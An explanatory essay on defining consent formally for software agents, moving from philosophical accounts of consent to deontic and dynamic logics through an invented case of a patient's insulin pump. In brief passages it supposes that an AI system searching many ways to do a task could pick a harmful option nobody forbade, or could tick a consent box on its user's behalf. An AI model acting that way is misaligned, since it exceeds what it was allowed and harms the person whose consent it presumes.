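# Writing consent as a formal condition on agents, information and time

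## What is consent, and what must a formal definition of it contain?

By consenting, a person makes it permissible for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. A patient consents to an operation, a car owner to a neighbour's borrowing the car, and a volunteer to the use of her medical data. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) calls this permissive consent and describes it by its effect, which is to release other people from duties. He says philosophers still disagree about the conditions under which consent creates a permission, what a person must do to consent, and what determines which actions she has permitted.

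People mostly get by without an exact definition of consent, because doctors, judges and neighbours can use their judgment in odd cases. A computer program that checks for consent needs the definition beforehand, in logic or in code. A formal definition is meant to be precise enough for the program to determine, from the facts it has, whether a given person has validly agreed to a given act.

### Ana's case

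This invented example illustrates most of the difficulties in defining consent. Ana has diabetes and wears an insulin pump. On Monday at 09:00 she lets a clinic's software agent (a program that acts on its own within limits) change her pump's dose by up to 10% and send her glucose readings to a research group until Friday. Her insurer has said that refusing to share readings will raise her premium. On Wednesday at 20:00 she withdraws the sharing. On Thursday at 03:00 low blood sugar leaves her confused, and she answers a request from the agent.

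Even if Ana tapped only one button on Monday, she gave two consents, one to the sharing and one to the agent adjusting her pump. The insurer's warning concerns only the sharing. Her withdrawal on Wednesday ends the sharing, but the agent may keep adjusting the pump. A program that stored Monday's tap as a single consent would handle the withdrawal incorrectly.

### Consent as a normative power

A normative power is the ability to change duties and permissions by an act intended to change them. The idea goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who broke rights down into four elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines them as follows:

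- A has a *privilege* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it.
- A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
- A has a *power* if and only if A can alter her own or another's Hohfeldian elements.
- B has an *immunity* if and only if A cannot alter B's elements.

Before Monday, Ana has a claim that the clinic leave her pump alone, and the clinic has the matching duty to her. When she consents, she uses a power to waive that claim within limits, and the clinic gains a privilege. Everyone else still has a duty to leave the pump alone. She also has an immunity, since neither the research group nor the insurer can waive the claim on her behalf. Waiving the claim is the mildest use of her power over it. In the encyclopedia's example, the owner of a computer can let others touch it, abandon it, or transfer it permanently, each a different exercise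 of power over the same claim.

So consent and permission belong to different levels. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called rules about what people may do "primary" and rules about how people change them "secondary". A formal language whose only words are "permitted" and "forbidden" can describe Ana's situation before and after 09:00, but not what she did at 09:00.

The resulting permission is also limited, because consent removes only one duty owed to the person who gives it. Other duties, to her or to other people, can remain. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, notes that borrowing a car with the owner's consent can still be wrong all things considered, for example if the owner's family badly needs it. If the agent raises Ana's insulin by 8% while her glucose is already falling, it stays within her consent, but the clinic has still failed in its duty of care.

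In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig goes much further and denies that consent changes what is permissible at all. He challenges those who think it does to name a range of actions that are impermissible before consent and permissible after it, which he thinks is hard. He also finds it puzzling that consent could add to, or subtract from, reasons that existed before it was given. The narrow reading greatly weakens the challenge, because someone who holds only that consent cancels a duty to Ana needn't find acts that change from forbidden to allowed outright. The puzzle about reasons remains, but a formal definition doesn't have to solve it, since such a definition stipulates the effect of consent without explaining it.

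### Is consent in the mind, in the message, or in both?

In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger sorts theories of consent into three groups. On attitudinal views, which other writers call mental-state views, consent is an inner attitude, such as deciding that one has no complaint against the act. Words and signatures are only evidence of that attitude. On performative views, consent is an observable act that the consenting person intends the other person to recognise as giving permission. Hybrid views require both the attitude and its communication.

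Hurtig argues that a person can consent without communicating it. He reconstructs the opposing argument from three premises: consent changes the moral relations between two people, the change happens only if the receiver is aware of the consent, and the receiver is aware only if the giver communicates it. He rejects the second premise. A legislature can create a right for someone who hasn't heard of it, and people can learn of a moral change after it has happened. Suppose you write to a friend asking to stay at his house. He reads your letter on Monday and posts a reply that evening saying you are welcome, which you read on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that your friend consented on Monday and that you found out on Wednesday. He adds that a paralysed patient may consent to an operation and be unable to tell the surgeon.

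Bolinger instead argues from the purpose of consent. She imagines a world without consent, where an operation on Arnold is permissible only if he stably and autonomously desires it. Beth, a conscientious surgeon, can't see his desires. If he says he wants the operation but is lying or mistaken, she will seriously wrong him by operating. She might reasonably refuse, leaving Arnold without a surgeon. Consent is supposed to fix this by letting Arnold take the risk on himself. But if consent itself depends on Arnold's state of mind, Beth still bears the risk. Attitudinal theorists answer that she would at least be blameless if she acted on good evidence. Bolinger thinks this is not enough, because Beth wanted to avoid wronging Arnold and being blameless would only excuse her for having done so.

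Performative views have the same problem, because the act must be done with the right intention. Joseph Raz's 1986 definition, as quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, requires behaviour accompanied by three beliefs, which a film of the behaviour might not show. The person consenting must believe that her behaviour will change someone else's normative situation, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it that way.

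The choice of theory therefore determines what a machine that observes only behaviour can establish. If consent is an attitude, the machine can have evidence of consent but can never establish it. Its makers could still hope to prove a weaker property, that it acts only on good evidence of consent. If consent requires both an attitude and communication, the machine can rule out consent when there is no communication, but communication alone doesn't settle the matter. If consent is only an attitude, the machine can't even rule it out this way. Renzo gives a case where a father watches through a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father silently waives his claim to the money so that his son won't be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, though he admits that not everyone will, and the father did nothing that anyone could observe.

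Renzo shows why analogies haven't settled whether consent requires communication. Each side chooses a comparison that already assumes its answer. Those who require communication compare consent to promising, which also requires it. Their opponents compare consent to abandoning property, which they think a person can do silently.

Bolinger's own proposal suits a machine best. She leaves the core theory of consent open and adds a convention on top, much as saying "I promise" binds even an insincere speaker. In symbols, B has A's permission when

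$$\text{Core}(A)\;\lor\;\big(\text{Communicates}(A)\land\neg\text{Cancels}(A)\land\neg\text{Undermined}(B)\big)$$

Core(A) means that A consents in whatever sense the best theory requires. Undermined(B) means that B's best available evidence counts against reading the message as consent. A program may never learn whether the first half is true. If it is cautious, it can ignore that half and act only when the second half is true. It will then sometimes fail to act when it has permission, but it will never act without permission.

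The difficulty is now to define "communicates". For Bolinger, a behaviour communicates consent only if it is public knowledge in the community that the behaviour signals consent, and only if everyone can generally avoid it without undue burden. Both conditions depend on facts outside the message, such as whether people generally know that a button marked "Continue" hands their glucose readings to researchers. Ana can avoid the button only by paying a higher premium, so the insurer's warning seems relevant to the second condition, even though Bolinger sets coercion aside. Bolinger adds that when a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the person giving consent, the receiver may not rely on a weak signal if a stronger one is easy to get. A software agent can ask again with almost no effort, but being asked at three in the morning is a burden for Ana.

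Renzo and Healey think that all this focuses too much on the giver. For Renzo, full consent needs a receiver who is sensitive to the giver's state of mind. Otherwise the consent is defective, and the receiver owes the giver something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, imagines a wife, Mary, who can raise a physical barrier at will against a husband who doesn't recognise that he needs her consent. She has complete control over whether he touches her, but something is still badly wrong between them. Healey makes the claim mainly for close relationships and doubts how far it applies to arm's-length dealings, so it may not apply to a pump. Still, one could turn both ideas into a test for software by asking whether the agent would have left the dose alone if Ana had said no. If it would have changed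 the dose anyway, it didn't act on her consent, even if she gave it.

### What makes consent valid

Valid consent is consent given with enough information, capacity and freedom to change what others may do. If any of these is missing, a person can say yes without changing anyone's duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses "informed consent" as shorthand for all three conditions. A fourth condition concerns what happens after consent is given.

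- *Information*: the giver knows enough about what she is agreeing to.
- *Capacity*: she is able, at that moment, to make the decision.
- *Freedom*: nobody has got her agreement by coercion or manipulation.
- *Withdrawal*: she can end the consent later, and her ending it has effect.

Theories of understanding, legal tests of capacity and theories of coercion define these words more exactly, but in conflicting ways. John Kleinig and Hurtig also disagree about whether a yes that fails the conditions is consent at all. Kleinig says that invalid consent is no more consent than an invalid vote is a vote. Hurtig criticises this view and prefers the comparison with arguments, since an invalid argument is still an argument. Hurtig's usage is more practical for a formal definition, because a system has to store what Ana answered on Thursday at 03:00 before anyone can ask whether the answer counted.

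The conditions for valid refusal may also differ from those for valid consent. According to the encyclopedia, a person's refusal of an intervention in their body often stands even when they lack the capacity or information to authorise the intervention. So a program shouldn't treat Ana's "no" at 03:00 as void just because it would treat her "yes" as void.

### Building the predicate

A predicate is a formula that is true or false once its blanks, which logicians call arguments, are filled in. The simplest candidate for consent, Consents(Ana), is useless because a person always consents to something in particular.

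The first addition is a receiver, which gives Consents(*g*, *r*), where *g* is the giver and *r* is the receiver. Ana's consent to the clinic does not give her insurer permission. Philosophers usually make simple assumptions about the giver and receiver. Hurtig, for example, assumes that they are separate, individual persons able to act on moral considerations, and explicitly excludes corporate bodies. Ana's case doesn't fit this assumption, because the receivers include a clinic, a research group and a piece of software.

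The next blank is for the action. In the encyclopedia's wording, A consents to B's doing something "under a certain description". Its example is a man who consents to a physician's touching his testicles as part of a cancer exam, but not to the same touch under another description. The blank therefore takes a description, α, rather than an event. One change to Ana's pump can be an 8% increase, the third increase this week and a trial run of the clinic's new dosing software. She agreed to it as an 8% increase. Even though the increase is the trial run, a program can't infer from her consent to the increase that she consented to the trial run. The same substitution is harmless in most of mathematics.

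Descriptions must also be exact about small details that Ana probably didn't consider. "By up to 10%" could mean 10% of Monday's dose or 10% of the dose at the time of each increase, in which case five increases in a row add up to about 61%. "Until Friday" could mean until the start of Friday or until the end of it. It could also apply only to the sharing, though the more cautious reading, used below, applies it to the dose as well.

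The fourth blank is purpose, *p*. It should be separate from the description because the act doesn't reveal it. The research group receives the same readings whether it wants to study diabetes or sell the file. Purpose could instead be part of the description, and the cancer exam suggests that people treat it that way.

The fifth is the giver's information, *i*, which consists of what the clinic had told her and what she understood of it when she agreed. Two patients can tap the same button with very different *i*. Anything Ana learns on Tuesday is not part of Monday's *i*, though it may give her a reason to withdraw.

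The last element, time *t*, consists of the moment *s* at which the giver consents and the period *T* that the consent covers. The moment *s* depends on the theory of consent. In Hurtig's exchange of letters, on the attitudinal view, the friend consents when he makes up his mind. If consent requires an attempt to communicate, he consents when he posts his letter, and if it requires the receiver's knowledge, he consents on Wednesday. Renzo objects that the last view makes consent depend on luck, because an email granting permission may end up in a spam filter. Messages between computers also wait in queues, so whether an agent that acts during the wait has permission depends on the theory.

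The finished predicate is Consents(*g*, *r*, α, *p*, *i*, *t*), with *t* = (*s*, *T*). Ana's tap on Monday makes two instances of it true.

| Argument | Dose | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Giver *g* | Ana | Ana |
| Receiver *r* | The clinic, through its agent | The clinic as sender, the research group as recipient |
| Action α | Changing the pump's dose by up to 10% | Sending her glucose readings |
| Purpose *p* | Treating her diabetes | Research |
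| Information *i* | What she knew on Monday about dose changes | What she knew on Monday about the research |
| Time *t* | Monday 09:00; until Friday | Monday 09:00; until Friday |

Neither the insurer's warning nor the withdrawal has a row. The warning bears on whether the second consent is valid, and the withdrawal is a later event that ends that consent.

### Act, record, validity and permission

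The word "consent" is easily used for four different things. The *consent act* is the observable word, click or gesture by which Ana signals agreement. The *consent record* is the stored data documenting that the act took place, its time and its scope, meaning the actions, purposes, recipients and period covered. *Valid consent* is consent that meets the conditions above. The *permission* is what the clinic has as a result. Each of the first three can be present without the next.

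Bolinger describes a case in which there is a record of consent but no act of consent. A nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and mistakenly says that he saw the patient sign it. The patient never signed and doesn't agree to the surgery. Bolinger concludes that if the doctor operated, she would be blameless but would still wrong the patient and owe the patient compensation. Software that reads a consent database likewise always relies on a record that may be wrong. There can also be an act of consent without a record, as in one of Hurtig's examples, where a volunteer fills out a consent form that goes missing before it reaches the researcher.

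When a patient doesn't protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe, the encyclopedia counts the silence as tacit consent, because a convention makes it a signal. Presumed consent, which doctors invoke for an unconscious patient in an emergency, involves no act of consent. On its more defensible reading, it is a claim about what the patient would have agreed to if she could. A system that files it under the same predicate as Ana's tap therefore records an act that never happened. If the emergency treatment is permissible, the record should give the emergency as the reason.

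The step from valid consent to permission also depends on time. At a moment *u*, the clinic may do α for purpose *p* without wronging Ana if three things are true together:

$$\text{Valid}(g,r,\alpha,p,i,(s,T))\;\land\;u\in T\;\land\;\neg\text{Withdrawn}(g,r,\alpha,p,[s,u])$$

The last term is true if she hasn't withdrawn this consent between giving it and *u*. It is still true on Thursday for the dose, but it becomes false at 20:00 on Wednesday for the sharing. The formula gives only a sufficient condition, because permissions have other sources. Healey mentions a third party whom the law authorises to permit treatment for a patient who can't decide. "Without wronging Ana" is also shorthand for not breaching the single duty that her consent cancels.

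### World model, safety specification and verifier

To prove anything about how the agent treats Ana, an engineer needs three more pieces. One is a *world model*, a formal description of how actions change the state of the world, including the people in it. Here it would include the pump's dose, Ana's glucose level, who has which readings, and what she has said. It would also need to include a link that is easy to leave out, which is that more insulin lowers blood sugar, and low blood sugar can leave a person confused. The agent's own dose changes can therefore take away Ana's capacity to answer its next question.

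A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes or actions are acceptable. For example, it could require that the agent send a reading only while valid consent covers that action. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds how far a system meets its specification in the world model.

The proof holds only "in the world model", which limits what it can establish. If the specification requires only that a consent record exist before each transfer, a verifier can check the program against it, but an agent working from a mixed-up form will pass. If the specification requires valid consent, the world model must represent what Ana understood, whether she was able to decide and whether she was free to refuse, and the proof is only as reliable as those representations.

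## Can deontic logic express consent?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It grew from a 1951 analogy by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, that "obligatory" is to "permitted" roughly as "necessary" is to "possible". Valid consent produces a permission, so deontic logic is the natural first candidate for encoding consent.

### Permission in possible worlds

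Standard deontic logic works with possible worlds, each a complete way that things could go. Seen from any given world, some worlds are acceptable, and there must be at least one. The formula $\mathsf{O}\varphi$, "it is obligatory that φ", is true if φ holds in every acceptable world. Weak permission is the absence of a contrary obligation:

$$\mathsf{P}_w\varphi := \neg\mathsf{O}\neg\varphi$$

A proposition φ is weakly permitted if it holds in at least one acceptable world. This fits consent badly, because a weak permission can exist without anyone granting it. If a clinic's rules don't mention selling Ana's glucose readings, no obligation forbids the sale, so it is weakly permitted. Ana's claims, however, bind the clinic until she waives them. An engineer could add a rule against any use of her body or data except what she has allowed, but the exceptions would then need their own logic.

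Strong permission is more demanding. Von Wright suggested reading it as sufficiency, and the logician Johan van Benthem later made the idea precise. In the definition given by Li, in *Deontic Sufficiency in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, an action is strongly permitted if every world where it occurs is acceptable. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, sets the two kinds side by side, with *d* standing for "all normative demands are met":

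$$\mathsf{P}_w\varphi = \Diamond(d\land\varphi)\qquad\qquad \mathsf{P}_{all}\varphi = \Box(\varphi\rightarrow d)$$

The diamond means "in some world" and the box means "in every world".

### Surgery with and without anaesthetic

Suppose a patient agrees to surgery under anaesthetic. Let *s* stand for "the surgery takes place" and *a* for "she has an anaesthetic". An engineer records her consent as a weak permission for the two together, and a program reasons as follows:

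$$\begin{aligned}1.\;& (s\land a)\rightarrow s && \text{propositional logic}\\ 2.\;& \mathsf{P}_w(s\land a)\rightarrow \mathsf{P}_w s && \text{from 1}\end{aligned}$$

Step 2 holds because an acceptable world that contains surgery and an anaesthetic also contains surgery. The program's list of permitted actions now includes plain "surgery". If the program treats every entry as something it may do in any way, it can operate on her while she is awake.

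The engineer might switch to strong permission and record simply that she consents to surgery. The inference then runs in the opposite direction:

$$\begin{aligned}1.\;& (s\land\neg a)\rightarrow s && \text{propositional logic}\\ 2.\;& \mathsf{P}_{all}\,s\rightarrow \mathsf{P}_{all}(s\land\neg a) && \text{from 1}\end{aligned}$$

If every world with surgery is acceptable, so is every world with surgery without anaesthetic, surgery by an untrained student or surgery on the wrong knee. Li notes that logicians consider this kind of strengthening problematic when the operator stands for permission. It is less worrying for Li's main topic, sufficient conditions for reaching a goal.

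We can locate the mistake with a small model in which the acceptable worlds are those where the patient has either both the surgery and the anaesthetic or neither.

| Sentence | Weakly permitted? | Strongly permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery with an anaesthetic | Yes | Yes |
| Surgery | Yes | No |
| Surgery without an anaesthetic | No | No |

Every entry in this table is correct. The weak permission for "surgery" is true, but it is useless as an instruction because it means only that some way of operating is acceptable. The strong permission for "surgery" is false, so the engineer was wrong to record it. To use strong permission correctly, she would need a description detailed enough that every way of satisfying it is acceptable, and no consent form contains one.

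Adding conditions doesn't solve this. Li studies a conditional version, "given φ, it suffices to do ψ", which is true if all worlds with both φ and ψ are among the best worlds with φ. An engineer could use it to permit surgery given an anaesthetic. But in Li's logic, a conditional permission still holds when anything is added to its condition, so surgery is still strongly permitted given an anaesthetic and a patient who has just shouted "stop". Expressing withdrawal requires a logic that allows exceptions and represents time.

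### Free choice permission

Von Wright noticed another way in which ordinary permission differs from weak permission. If someone tells you that you may work or relax, you normally take it that you may work, that you may relax, and that the choice is yours. The principle of free choice permission is

$$\mathsf{P}(p\lor q)\rightarrow(\mathsf{P}p\land\mathsf{P}q)$$

People often consent in this way. A patient who lets a nurse take blood from her left or right arm has agreed to the left and agreed to the right. Weak permission doesn't validate the principle, since an acceptable world with *p* or *q* in it may contain only *p*. Adding it as an axiom is disastrous, as Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show in four lines:

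$$\begin{aligned}1.\;& p\rightarrow(p\lor q) && \text{propositional logic}\\ 2.\;& \mathsf{P}p\rightarrow\mathsf{P}(p\lor q) && \text{from 1}\\ 3.\;& \mathsf{P}p\rightarrow(\mathsf{P}p\land\mathsf{P}q) && \text{from 2, by free choice}\\ 4.\;& \mathsf{P}p\rightarrow\mathsf{P}q && \text{from 3}\end{aligned}$$

If anything is permitted, everything is. Step 2 is odd even by itself. In Shi's example, if a child may eat an apple, it follows that the child may "eat an apple or drink alcohol". The sufficiency reading validates free choice and blocks step 2, so it avoids the explosion, but it also allows surgery without an anaesthetic.

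Governatori and Rotolo think free choice is wrong as a general principle, even where it doesn't make everything permitted. In their example, etiquette allows dinner guests to eat or to talk but forbids talking while eating. Free choice implies that a guest may eat and that she may talk. While she eats, talking is both permitted and forbidden. She can avoid the contradiction only by doing neither, so she isn't really free to choose. The blood test has the same structure if the patient agreed to only one sample, from either arm. After the nurse has used the left arm, free choice still permits a sample from the right.

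Giving up free choice altogether also has a drawback. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a shop that lets customers whose clothes don't fit either exchange them for free or keep them and take a refund. Customers who use the permission to exchange must return the item in its original package. Without some form of free choice, a program can't derive "customers may exchange" from "customers may exchange or take the refund", so it can't derive the duty to use the original package either.

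Their repair relies on a second sense of "strong permission", for what some norm explicitly permits, written $\mathsf{P}_{ex}$ here. An explicit permission implies a weak one, but not the reverse. They then replace free choice with two guarded axioms:

$$\begin{aligned}&(\mathsf{P}_{ex}(p\lor q)\land\mathsf{O}\neg p)\rightarrow\mathsf{P}_{ex}\,q\\ &(\mathsf{P}_{ex}(p\lor q)\land\mathsf{P}_w p\land\mathsf{P}_w q)\rightarrow(\mathsf{P}_{ex}\,p\land\mathsf{P}_{ex}\,q)\end{aligned}$$

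The first axiom removes forbidden options, and the second grants each remaining option individually. Once the nurse has used the left arm, the right arm is forbidden and only the left stays permitted. The second axiom needs two kinds of permission because, with weak permission alone, its condition would already contain its conclusion and the axiom would add nothing.

Governatori and Rotolo reject the rule behind step 2 but keep the rule that logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable, so the surgery problem returns. "Surgery" is logically equivalent to "surgery with an anaesthetic or surgery without one". If nobody has forbidden either option, the second axiom turns consent to surgery into explicit permission for each. If somebody has forbidden surgery without an anaesthetic, the first axiom gives the right answer. The repair therefore protects a patient only against variants that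 somebody has thought to forbid. A human surgeon's training and common sense prevent most of the others. An AI system that searches through thousands of ways to carry out a task may find one that nobody forbade because nobody imagined it.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also guards free choice, and its notion of dynamic permission suits the unspoken parts of consent. An action is *dynamically permitted* if forbidding it would block the exercise of an explicit permission. Ana never mentioned letting the clinic's agent read her pump's current setting, but the agent needs that setting to raise her dose by 8%. On this approach, her consent to the change also covers the reading. An engineer would have to apply the idea strictly, since a program could be said to need almost any data about her to choose a better dose.

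Huimin Dong's *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning* (2017) argues against assuming that permission reduces to obligation. In the abstract of a later talk, printed in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, Dong proposes a solution that adds normality to the meaning of free choice permission. For consent, one could take this to mean that agreeing to surgery permits every normal way of performing it, which is close to how patients and surgeons actually understand each other. The proposal is less helpful for a new kind of agent, because there may be no normal way yet for software to adjust an insulin pump.

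### Consent as an update

The formulas so far are static, so they express the result of Ana's tap but not the tap itself. "The clinic may change the dose" would be true whether Ana had consented, a court had ordered the treatment, or the clinic had never had a duty to leave the pump alone.

A logic of change adds a symbol for events. If *e* is an event, $[e]\varphi$ means that φ holds after *e*. The logic also needs directed duties, which show who owes what to whom. Write $\mathsf{O}_{c\to a}$ for what the clinic *c* owes to Ana *a*, and $\mathsf{Do}_c\,d$ for "the clinic sees to it that the dose changes by up to 10%". Her consent then has this form:

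$$\big(\mathsf{O}_{c\to a}\neg\mathsf{Do}_c\,d\;\land\;\mathit{Pre}\big)\;\rightarrow\;[\mathit{consent}_a]\,\neg\mathsf{O}_{c\to a}\neg\mathsf{Do}_c\,d$$

*Pre* stands for whatever must be true for Ana's act to take effect. If it is true, the clinic's duty to her exists before the act and is gone afterwards.

Earlier logicians tried to do without events. Dong and Roy (2021) explain in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* that Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl treated a legal power as a kind of permission. On Lindahl's definition, *j* has the power to impose a duty on *i* if *j* may see to it that *i* has the duty. This confuses being able to change the law with being allowed to. Suppose a man promises his brother not to lend out his car and then lends it to a neighbour. He wasn't allowed to consent, but he did, and the neighbour may drive the car. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in Maranhão and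 colleagues' volume, give a real example from canon law, under which priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but are no longer allowed to use them.

Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, takes up a contrast from the logician David Makinson. Someone who acts without permission must expect a sanction, but someone who lacks the power to perform an act fails to perform it. Her example is a written and witnessed statement that she hereby gives Trump Tower to the reader, which has no effect because she doesn't own the tower. Software makes it easy to confuse power with technical access. If an app's interface lets an AI agent tick a consent box for its user, the agent can produce a consent record, but that doesn't mean it has the power to consent for the user.

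Markovich describes a power by what would happen if its holder used it. If *x* makes the right kind of legal statement, *y* gains or loses some duty or power. She borrows from public announcement logic, a branch of epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge), to make this precise. An announcement deletes the worlds where it is false, and one then checks which duties remain.

This borrowed formalism is awkward for consent in two ways. First, Markovich's condition is automatically met in any world where the person doesn't make the statement, so almost anyone could count as having almost any power. Dong and Roy discuss such vacuous powers as a problem for the whole method. Second, deleting worlds works better for creating duties than for cancelling them. If a plain fact holds in every acceptable world, it still holds in those that remain after some are deleted, so the duty survives. Consent has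 to make some previously unacceptable worlds acceptable.

Dong and Roy's own system is more flexible. They rank worlds by how well one agent meets its duties to another, and they represent a legal act by an *action model* with four parts:

- a set of possible actions
- a ranking of these actions
- preconditions, which determine when each action is possible (for example, a seller must own the goods)
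- postconditions, which determine what facts each action changes

Combining the action model with the old ranking of worlds gives a new ranking, from which the new duties follow. Public announcements are a special case. Dong and Roy also insist on covering powers that third parties hold. In their example, a driver parks without displaying her permit, but the city has no claim to a fine until an officer who has the power to issue a ticket issues one. A model of consent needs to include third parties too, such as a patient's guardian.

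### Ensuring and admitting an outcome

The symbol $\mathsf{Do}$ comes from logics of agency, the best known of which is STIT, short for "seeing to it that". An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every outcome that may follow from its action. These logics let an engineer distinguish "the clinic may change the dose" from "the dose may change", which would also cover a change made by a stranger. They can also represent how one agent influences another's choices, which matters for coercion.

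Most actions in medicine don't guarantee their outcomes, so a permission stated in terms of outcomes is ambiguous. Shi distinguishes an action that *ensures* an outcome from one that only *admits* it, leaving it possible. In Shi's example, a factory may dump any amount of a pollutant into a river "as long as the fish is not killed". Another factory upstream may dump up to 60 grams a day, and more than 100 grams in total kills the fish. Combining the two kinds of action with weak and strong permission gives four kinds of permission.

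| Permission | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, to ensure | Every action that ensures the outcome is permitted | The factory may dump up to 40 grams |
| Strong, to admit | Every action that admits the outcome is permitted | The factory may dump up to 100 grams |
| Weak, to ensure | Some permitted action ensures the outcome | A contract requires at least 30 grams, and 35 is safe |
| Weak, to admit | Some permitted action admits the outcome | A contract requires at least 50 grams, and 60 may be safe |

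Shi proves that none of the four can be defined from the others, although ensuring and admitting coincide when there is a single agent and no chance.

Suppose Ana tells the agent that it may make any change that keeps her glucose in a safe range. Her glucose also depends on what she eats and how much she moves. If she means changes that ensure safety whatever she eats and however much she moves, she may have permitted almost nothing. If she means changes that could turn out to be safe, she has permitted a large increase that is safe only if she eats a huge breakfast. She presumably means changes that are very likely to be safe, but none of the four permissions includes a probability.

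The logics of power and of agency have different strengths. Markovich's action operator satisfies only two principles, that agents succeed in what they see to and that equivalent sentences are interchangeable, so very little follows from it about what the clinic can bring about in Ana's body. Shi's models do represent this, and checking a formula in a finite model is fast, taking time roughly proportional to the formula's length times the model's size. But the permitted actions in each state are given in advance. Ana's consent could be an action that leads to a state with more permitted actions, but nothing in the model would distinguish it from any other event with the same effect. An engineer who wants to represent both her act and its medical consequences needs elements of both logics.

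### Consent under a description

The two descriptions of the change to Ana's pump, "an 8% increase" and "a trial run of the new dosing software", aren't logically equivalent, because in some worlds the dose rises by 8% and nobody is testing anything. Weak permission can therefore distinguish them. Sufficiency can't distinguish them, because if every world with an 8% increase is acceptable, then the worlds where that increase is a trial are acceptable too.

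Logically equivalent sentences are harder, because they hold in exactly the same worlds. In standard deontic logic, anyone who permits one permits the other. Critics of this rule point out that it makes "it is permitted to eat an apple or not" equivalent to "it is permitted to sell a house or not". Governatori and Rotolo reply that the example is strange because each sentence permits something that is bound to be true. They also warn that without the rule some obviously contradictory duties become consistent, such as a duty to do *p* or *q* and a duty to do neither. Their reply doesn't help with consent to surgery, because surgery isn't bound to happen, and rewriting it as "surgery with an anaesthetic or surgery without one" turns the patient's consent into an offer of either option, which she never made.

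Truthmaker semantics, which Kit Fine did most to develop, separates such sentences by replacing whole worlds with states, which can be as small as a single fact. An exact truthmaker for a sentence is a state that makes it true and contains nothing irrelevant. A state makes "*p* and *q*" true if it combines a truthmaker for each part, and it makes "*p* or *q*" true if it is a truthmaker for either part. Every truthmaker for the long version of "surgery" includes a fact about the anaesthetic, so the long version has different truthmakers from the short one.

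A sentence can now count as permitted if all its exact truthmakers are permitted. Free choice follows, and both surgery derivations fail, because a surgery state can be permitted while a larger state that includes the lack of anaesthetic isn't, and permission for a large state doesn't necessarily extend to its parts. The drawback is that permission for "surgery" no longer settles much, since every real operation takes place with or without an anaesthetic and the permission covers neither case. For consent this seems right, since a program that can't derive an answer should look at the rest of the form or ask. Truthmakers don't settle the case of the trial run, though, because whether the increase and the trial are one state or two depends on how the engineer divides the world into states.

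### Permission bases

Another way to respect descriptions is to store them literally. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) builds a logic around a *permission base*, a finite list of explicit allowances written by a system's designer. A sentence is explicitly permitted only if it appears on the list, so listing *p* does not by itself explicitly permit "*p* or *p*".

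The list determines which states are best. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance that the other does. An action is *implicitly* permitted in given circumstances if it occurs in at least one of the best states where those circumstances hold. Ciabattoni and colleagues also define *tacit* permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, and say that an agent shouldn't act on it alone. This account fits consent much better than standard deontic logic, because silence no longer gives an agent a reason to act.

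The test case is a robot at a crossing. Its list of permissions has two entries: it may cross on green, and it may cross on green or flashing orange if nothing is coming from the right. The logic permits crossing on green but doesn't derive permission to cross on red, or on orange unless the robot also knows that the right is clear. The logic also blocks the explosion of free choice. For explicit permissions, though not for implicit ones, it blocks the child's inference from permission to have an apple to permission to have "an apple or alcohol".

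The surgery problem remains in a milder form. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that if α is on the list, then α is implicitly permitted in any circumstances where α is possible. So if "surgery" is on the list and there is no anaesthetic, the agent may still operate, as long as surgery without an anaesthetic is physically possible. If the list contains "surgery with an anaesthetic" instead, this does not follow. The engineer still has to write the right description, but she doesn't have to make it complete, which sufficiency would require.

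The approach also makes automatic checking harder. Deciding whether a formula is always true in this logic is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Without explicit allowances, the problem is co-NP-complete, which computer scientists believe to be easier. The list is also fixed in the version that Ciabattoni and colleagues study in detail. They leave changes in permissions and permissions to grant permissions to future work, but Ana's consent involves both a change and a power to make it.

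### The giver's state of mind

Ana's beliefs and intentions don't appear in any of these formulas, though they could enter through the preconditions of a consent act. In Dong and Roy's system, an engineer could require that Ana be informed, capable and free before her act has any effect. But Dong and Roy deliberately leave out an operator for knowledge, so "informed" would just be a label that is either true or false. An epistemic logic could at least define "informed" in terms of what she knows.

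Markovich comes closest to dealing with capacity. She distinguishes the capacity to have rights, which everyone has, from the capacity to change them, which children and some people with impaired minds partly or completely lack. German law calls the first *Rechtsfähigkeit* and the second *Handlungsfähigkeit*. At three in the morning, Ana still has her claim against the clinic but may be temporarily unable to waive it. Markovich's formula records whether Ana has the power to waive it, but not what makes her lose that power.

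The choice of event also commits a logic to a theory of consent. Markovich holds that people exercise legal powers through utterances, broadly understood to include putting money on a shop counter. On that view, Renzo's father changes nothing when he silently waives his claim while his son takes the money. Dong and Roy's action models, by contrast, could include his unobserved decision as an event.

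Ciabattoni and colleagues plan to add knowledge, mainly that of the acting agent, such as a robot's uncertainty about the colour of a traffic light. A clinic's agent would need this too, since it can be wrong about whether Ana is awake enough to answer. If its designers set "capable" to true by default, her confused yes at 03:00 satisfies the precondition, and the logic correctly derives a permission that she never validly gave.

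## How do privacy policy languages represent consent?

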